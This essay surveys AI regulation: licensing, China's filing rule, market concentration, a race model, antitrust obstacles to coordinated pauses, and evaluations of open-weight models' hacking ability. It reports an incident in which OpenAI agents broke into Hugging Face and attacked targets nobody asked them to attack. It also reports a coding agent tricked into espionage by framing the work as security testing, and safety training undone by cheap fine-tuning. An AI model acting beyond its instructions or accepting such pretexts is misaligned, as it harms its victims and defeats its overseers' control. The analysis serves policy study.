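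In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) compare licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. They assess whether each one suits the harm it is meant to prevent and whether it is technically and institutionally feasible, and they caution against rushing into heavy regulation. A shorter version, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. It favours reporting of harmful incidents and government-supervised outside audits, because these would let officials learn about the risks and check companies' claims without a large new staff.

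These measures would have been easier to introduce in 2023 and would produce the evidence that a licensing agency needs, but they cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that a licence would also be insufficient on its own, particularly if it covered only models above a certain scale.

### Why the president could not license models alone

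President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, but it did not create a licence. An executive order cannot give the government powers over private companies that no statute provides. For frontier models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer private industry for national defence and collect information about it. Companies that trained models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. They did not have to wait for a reply before releasing a model. Salvador noted in August 2024 that no existing model had crossed that threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

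Biden's lawyers could have looked for more power in older statutes. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the Defense Production Act and the export-control rules among the most promising sources of authority, but concludes that a full system of licensing and tracking would almost certainly need new legislation.

Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim power over a matter of great economic or political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from reading the decades-old Clean Air Act as permission to shift electricity generation away from coal. A president who used a 1950 law to require licences for frontier AI would invite the same objection. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that Congress must act first.

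The Supreme Court then made it harder for agencies to fill gaps in the law. Since Chevron v. NRDC (1984), judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so in the text. A licensing law would therefore need to define which models it covers and what the agency may demand, or at least state plainly that the agency can decide. Detailed definitions hold up better in court but go out of date quickly.

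These limits apply to binding orders. They did not stop the Trump administration from setting up a "voluntary" framework in 2026 that the Center for American Progress describes as licensing in all but name.

### China's filing rule

China introduced mandatory checks while American senators were still discussing them. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, joined six other agencies in issuing interim measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The measures require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if it offers the public in mainland China a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. They do not apply to a company that develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the public in China.

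In practice, China's filing rule works as an approval requirement. A company submits documents and test results to the regulator's provincial office, officials can test the service themselves, and the company waits for the filing to go through before a full public launch. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until August 31, along with the first group of services to clear the process.

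A technical document of February 2024 from China's cybersecurity standards committee set out what the assessment should contain. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state and damage to the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company has to prepare three sets of questions:

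| Set of questions | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. The company must also check samples of its training data. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

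China's experience weakens the claim that mandatory approval must halt AI development. Under the rule, the regulator handled hundreds of services, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI reached or came close to the frontier. It is unclear how much faster they would have moved without the rule. Developers also had clear targets, because the state had already decided which content it would not tolerate and could turn that decision into a list of questions.

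Such a list is much harder to write for hacking or biological weapons. A pass mark of 90 percent may be enough for a government that wants to limit how often citizens see forbidden content, but a model that refused nine out of ten requests for help with a weapon would still help anyone who kept asking. The rule also applies only to public services inside China, so it does not stop a company from training a dangerous model or offering it only to users abroad.

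The United States could not copy China's filing rule. The First Amendment would almost certainly forbid the rule's central test, which judges political content. The rule also works partly because Chinese companies have little prospect of defeating the regulator in court, whereas an American agency would have to expect a lawsuit over its first important refusal.

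## Do the harms come from concentrated markets or from the technology? The dispute since 2023

Critics who feared that licences would entrench a few companies also disagreed with supporters of licensing about where the harm comes from. If AI is dangerous mainly because a handful of companies control it, a licence that only they can obtain makes the problem worse. But each additional developer adds risk if the danger comes from what the models can do.

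### Two diagnoses and a third view

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, focused its report *2023 Landscape* on market power. It argued that current AI depends on data, computing power and access to customers on a scale that only a few technology companies have. The Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopolies, made a similar case later that year in *AI in the Public Interest*. On this view, market structure leads to careless releases. A company that already owns the cloud service, phone software or search engine can put its model in front of users even if a competitor's is better. Users find it hard to leave, so the company has little reason to fix problems. The few companies rich enough to compete also rush out products to win the next market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an outright race between "a handful of unencumbered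 tech companies" a recipe for the worst outcomes.

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so the largest developer can spread its costs over the most customers. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. They wanted competition authorities to stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the products built on its model. They also wanted regulators to set standards for safety and reliability, because customers with no other supplier cannot enforce them.

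No company has a monopoly yet, since three American companies share the lead and several others follow. Computing power is more concentrated, at least by country. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters, and China about 15 percent. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres that offer AI chips.

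People who think the harms come from the technology reply that changing a model's owner would not change what it can do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that within 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. Safeguards can also fail under any owner. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo a model's safety training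 with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a slightly different case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test its safeguards and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. This concedes much to the other side, because developers make all of those choices under market pressure. The remaining disagreement is whether developers would choose better in a less concentrated market.

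Narayanan and Kapoor, who opposed licensing in 2023, reject this framing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that governments should put resilience, society's ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover, ahead of restricting models. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers, where that context is visible.

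The evidence on hacking partly supports them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, and that AI does not yet get attackers into networks with sound basic security. But they warn that models may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Resilience takes time to build, and a delayed or staged release can provide that time, so building resilience and restricting release conflict less than the essay implies.

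### Five harms, with one developer and with fifty

One way to separate the diagnoses is to imagine the same models in two markets, one where a single company develops every frontier model and one where 50 companies of equal size do.

| Harm | One developer | Fifty equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Remains, though one company can block an attacker everywhere | Remains, and an attacker can pick the weakest safeguards |
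| Agents acting outside their instructions | Remains | Remains, in more places |
| Lock-in and high prices | Severe | Mostly disappears, unless all 50 rent from the same few cloud companies |
| Political power | Severe | Smaller for each company, though they can lobby together |
| Sudden loss of access abroad | Severe | Remains if all 50 are in one country |

The risk of cyberattacks rises with the number of developers. Suppose that each developer has a 2 percent chance of releasing a model with badly broken safeguards. The chance that attackers find at least one such model is then 2 percent with one developer and 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent, with 50 independent developers. Real developers copy one another's methods, so their failures are not independent and the true increase would be smaller. But if there were only one developer, its mistake would reach every user at once,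 as Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their case against licensing.

The second row depends little on how anyone explains the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex routes through a computer system, and that the company had not reliably enforced any boundaries. They see a failure of containment that happened before any release, and criticise regulators for concentrating on public release. On either account, breaking up OpenAI would not have helped, except perhaps by changing how rushed the company was.

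Neither concentrated markets nor the technology itself explains why customers abroad lose access to models. Foreign customers lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of a government order, and a government can order 50 developers to cut off access almost as easily as one. A foreign hospital or ministry can protect itself by having suppliers in several countries or by keeping model weights on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems, so more American developers would not diversify supply much.

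The concentration diagnosis therefore explains prices, dependence and political influence well, and the technology diagnosis explains misuse and loss of control. The comparison does not show which group of harms is larger. It also assumes that market structure does not affect which models get built or when, although 50 companies in fierce competition might build dangerous models sooner than a monopolist would.

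### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how competition affects caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

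A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety. Suppose one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *d*. It has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster becomes more likely by *d*, so the expected cost is *d*/*n*. But the cut also raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ, and replacing a rival's victory with its own is worth *e* × *s*. The teams stop cutting when the cost equals the gain, which gives

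*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*),

or full safety if the result is above 1. With μ = 1, so that the widest possible gap in skill matters exactly as much as dropping all precautions, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 50 | 80% | 96% | 98% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, while skill reduces it. If μ is 3, five teams with enmity 0.5 choose full safety, because reducing safety no longer wins many races.

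The risk can be higher when each team knows its own skill, *x*. Each team then chooses *s* = *x* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). Weak teams take more risks to catch up, and stronger ones have to respond. With μ = 1 and enmity 0.5, this knowledge raises the risk from 0 to about 56 percent for two teams and from 60 to about 72 percent for five. If enmity is very low, adding teams can lower the risk in this version, because the best of five is likely to be more skilled than the best of two. At enmity 0.05, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 37 to 31 percent.

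These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model assumes that any team can have perfect safety if it gives up enough speed, so a lone developer is always safe. In reality, even a monopolist could not currently build a jailbreak-proof AI model. The model also leaves out misuse by customers, stolen weights, abuse of market power, a second race and any market reward for caution. Amodei says the market does reward caution, because recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices and rival companies then copy those practices. If that effect were strong, safety would help a team win. However, his own company gains most from this account, and he concedes that the effect works best for whoever is in the lead.

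The model does help explain why competitors might sincerely ask for a common rule. With five teams and enmity 0.5, each team's expected payoff is 0.24 if each chooses its own level of safety. If a government forces all five to full safety, the same team still wins most often on skill, but each team's expected payoff rises to 0.60, which no team can achieve alone. But a company that simply wanted to keep newcomers out would make the same request, so asking for regulation is weak evidence of a company's motives. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

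### What competition law can do

Merger control lets an authority block or reverse a deal that would substantially reduce competition, but AI developers have often made deals that stop short of a purchase. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot, and licensed its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this counted as a merger but cleared it in September. The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and concluded 15 months later that it had no power to review the deal, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it. The CMA also found that it could not review the investments in Anthropic by Amazon and by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

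An authority can also study a whole market. The CMA's 2024 review of general-purpose models found more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few technology companies. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on the deals between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Alphabet and Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies shares of revenue, some rights to be consulted and, in some cases, exclusivity, and required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and for competitors to get chips and engineers. The report took a year to produce, and it contained no accusations of lawbreaking and did not change any contract.

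Court cases have more force. The US government sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser, but barred exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini chatbot app and required it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The government had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the idea in March 2025.

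The order to share data is an access duty, which requires a dominant company to deal with its competitors. Campaigners want similar duties for cloud computing, which would require a company such as Amazon to offer its chips to every developer on equal terms. American courts seldom impose such duties without a proven violation, and a general rule would probably need a statute.

None of these tools lets an authority stop a dangerous release, because each depends on harm to competition. Under competition law, a small company that published the weights of a model that is very good at hacking would be a welcome new competitor. The tools are also slow, because an authority has to define a market, prove that a company dominates it and show that particular conduct caused harm, and the company can then appeal. The Google remedies came five years after the complaint, whereas a frontier model may be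 out of date within a year. Such a delay is tolerable when the problem is dependence on a cloud supplier, which builds up over many years.

The remedies also conflict with each other. Licensing raises the cost of entry, and publishing weights brings in competitors but gives up control over the model. An access duty could clash with a staged release, because the developer might have to serve customers sooner than it wanted. Smaller developers already see a problem with staged release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the US government would not publish its framework for reviewing frontier models or the list of "trusted partners" who get them early, and that only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed the framework.

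### When competitors agree to wait

Competition law can work against caution. If a leading developer delays a release alone, its competitors may overtake it, but if the developers all agree to delay, they may break the law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that no justification counts. A joint promise not to release new models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

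Courts might reject safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits that customers and state governments can bring whatever federal officials decide.

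The legal risk depends on the form the pause takes. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities triggers a pause by its developer and then by others with similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but companies have little reason to trust that the others will stop. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A direct agreement with notifications, checks and penalties is the most reliable version but carries the most legal risk, since those features prove that an agreement exists.

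This uncertainty seems to have limited more modest cooperation as well. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust concerns may explain why a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only publicly released models. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries to explain why companies do not collaborate more. The two federal agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidance from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened an inquiry into a possible replacement.

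The issue became public on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He wanted the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind welcomed his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued all four companies in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and friendly replies to an essay are weak evidence of that. But the speed of the suit supports Felstead's warning in June that litigation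 would follow. Anthropic's later steps, which Amodei announced in November, largely avoid the problem because they were unilateral.

### Proposals for an exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A House version with co-sponsors from both parties appeared the same day. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of a model. The risks it covers include help with biological or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control and theft by hostile states.

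Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay would first have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, and that at most an insubstantial part of the action served other ends. The attorney general could seek a court order against any agreement that failed this test or was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

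The exclusive-purpose test is hard to meet, because nearly every delay helps some participant commercially. A company with the best model on the market gains if its competitors postpone theirs. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise against signing. The bill would also exempt the notices from freedom of information requests, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn about an agreement that affected them. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and market-sharing applies only to the provision on exchanging information, so the exclusive-purpose test has to rule out both practices in agreements to delay.

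Senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Resistance grew after Amodei's essay. Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed licences for AI developers in 2023, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

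For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety agreements need special protection. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful, for instance through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing routes allow more coordination than the companies suggest. That is probably true of joint testing and shared warnings. A Justice Department letter would offer limited protection for an agreed delay, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states and so would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

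Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, they would not need an agreement with one another to do so. Such a law would also answer critics such as Karpf, who object to letting the industry set its own pace. But it would be a form of licensing, with the same need for reliable tests and a capable regulator. Neither a statute nor an exemption would make a developer in another country wait before publishing its weights.

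## Models that anyone can download, 2023–2026

Most rules on releasing AI models rely on the government's power over the company and the company's control over the model. Neither exists once a foreign developer has published an open-weight model. A fine or a lost licence has little effect on a developer that does no business in the country imposing it. Gomes cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's government model-testing body, that users can remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

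American officials knew most of this by 2024, but they saw little evidence that open models added much to existing dangers, so they decided not to restrict open weights. Open models have improved a great deal since then.

### The LLaMA leak and the idea of marginal risk

Meta limited LLaMA to approved researchers for only a week. It announced the model on February 24, 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and on March 3 someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Within about ten days, a programmer had a version running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had turned the smallest model into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600.

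In June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July, Meta released Llama 2 and let almost anyone download it, including businesses. The LLaMA leak had shown that one breach is enough to defeat restrictions on who gets the weights. It provided much less evidence about harm, because it was hard to say what criminals could do with LLaMA that they could not do before.

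*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The analyst first describes a specific threat, then assesses how serious it would be without open models and how well current defences handle it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and considers how hard the extra risk would be to defend against. The analyst also has to state the assumptions behind the answer.

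A model that writes convincing phishing emails, for example, adds little risk if criminals already write convincing ones and filters stop most of them, whoever wrote them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had skipped some of these steps. Researchers studying biological weapons had often shown that a model would give out dangerous information but had not checked whether a search engine would do the same. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated hacking to be low at the time, but found that open image generators had already worsened the problem of sexual images of real people made without their consent.

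Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for advice on open-weight models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, responded in July 2024 with a report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and stay ready to act. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

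The NTIA's advice to monitor open-weight models was reasonable for the models of 2024, but if officials discover that such a model is dangerous by watching how people use it, they are too late to restrict it. Monitoring gives useful warning only if dangerous abilities appear in closed models first and open models take some time to catch up.

### Chinese developers take the lead

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. The company, which worked under strict American limits on chip exports, claimed performance close to that of the leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing body, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that it was the most capable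 Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, and noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably became the best open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, though it remained well behind the strongest closed American models.

In 2023, the most likely publisher of a dangerous open-weight model was Meta, which Congress could question and regulate. By 2026, it was a company in China, and only the Chinese government was in a position to order such a company to delay a release. Beijing drafted export controls on some AI technologies in October 2026.

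### The British and American test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities while Moonshot still offered the model only as a hosted service. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026.

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a real vulnerability, discovered after 2023, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. To turn the flaw into a working attack, the model has to crash the program, then read and write memory that should be off limits, then take control of what the program does next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

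The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
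| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The closed models' average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The difference between K3 and the closed models was largest at the final stage, where K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it on 20 on average. But K3 was the first open-weight model to complete the network attack, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

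The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. They did not need to do this for K3, because its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore shows the gap in ability but overstates the gap in what a criminal could use, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on and block some of this work.

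K3's overall score for hacking ability is also less certain than the others. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run, so they estimated the score from ExploitBench alone, whose tasks all concern one piece of software. The network attack result is uncertain too, because it comes from only ten attempts. With one success in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

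Even a low success rate would matter if an attacker could keep trying. At 10 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent. A real network would make this harder, since each failed attempt might alert someone. The simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route through the network, which K3 could already access at the start. AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it access and directed it to attack.

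The assessment appeared four days before Moonshot published the weights. If K3 had done as well as the best closed models, AISI and CAISI could have warned the public, but neither had the power to delay the release. TechInformed reports that the weights came with a custom licence. The licence gives Moonshot grounds to sue a business that breaks its terms, but it does not stop criminals from using the model.

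### How far open models lag behind

In the same month, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

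The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the four on that test, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Others have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability, and its researcher Barry did the same for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days until an open model matched a closed model's earlier score.

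| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
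| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Open models seem to lag somewhat longer in hacking than in general ability, so a general benchmark can make an open model look more dangerous than it is. Raschka also put Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind, which is almost three months behind K3.1 Pro.

The newest official estimate is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December 8. AISI found that the gap had "broadly held" while the abilities of open models had risen. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company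 network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither got through the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model never refused. As before, nobody was defending the networks.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos from foreign nationals. Five months later anyone could download a model that was about as good at this kind of attack, so the order could have delayed foreign access to this capability by five months at most, even if it had stayed in force. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the best closed models of late 2026 at some point in 2027. In July 2026 AISI cautioned that open models might not reproduce the large jump in hacking ability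 that closed models had made that spring. Judging by K3.1 Pro, they have since reproduced a good part of it, but the next jump could take more or less time to copy.

### What governments can still do

A government can ask for tests while a model is only a hosted service, as K3 was for a week and a half. The tests have to include fine-tuning, because attackers will use it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, found that the result was weaker than its own closed model o3, and went ahead with the release. This was a sensible use of the marginal-risk idea, although OpenAI ran the test itself and wanted to publish.

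A legal duty to test would reach American and European developers but not Moonshot, unless Moonshot wanted something in return, such as access to a market. The US government has not imposed even that duty. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the voluntary review set up in 2026 covers certain closed models and, so far, no open ones. If the purpose is to catch mistakes that nobody can correct later, the review should put open models first.

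Governments could also regulate the cloud companies that rent out hardware for the largest models, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running K3. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter from the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, pointing out that cloud companies can verify customers, keep logs and limit the number of requests. Requiring them to do so would restore part of the control that the developer gave up. But the requirement would bind only providers within the government's reach, and a hostile state has its own chips.

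They would also cover less each year. Gomes notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, and that free programs now run compressed models on home computers. A duty on download sites to remove dangerous models would be hard to carry out because the sites host so many models. Hugging Face, the largest, held more than two million by 2025, and many users upload modified versions of other people's models.

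American politicians have pushed purchasing rules harder than any other option. The Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on November 20. They found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. A bill to promote American models was already moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*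 (2026).

In the foreword to the report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. The comparison holds for a service that a Chinese company operates. It is weaker for weights on an American server, because they need no connection to their developer and a customer can usually replace them without removing any equipment. The Homeland Security Committee's reply is that a model may contain behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

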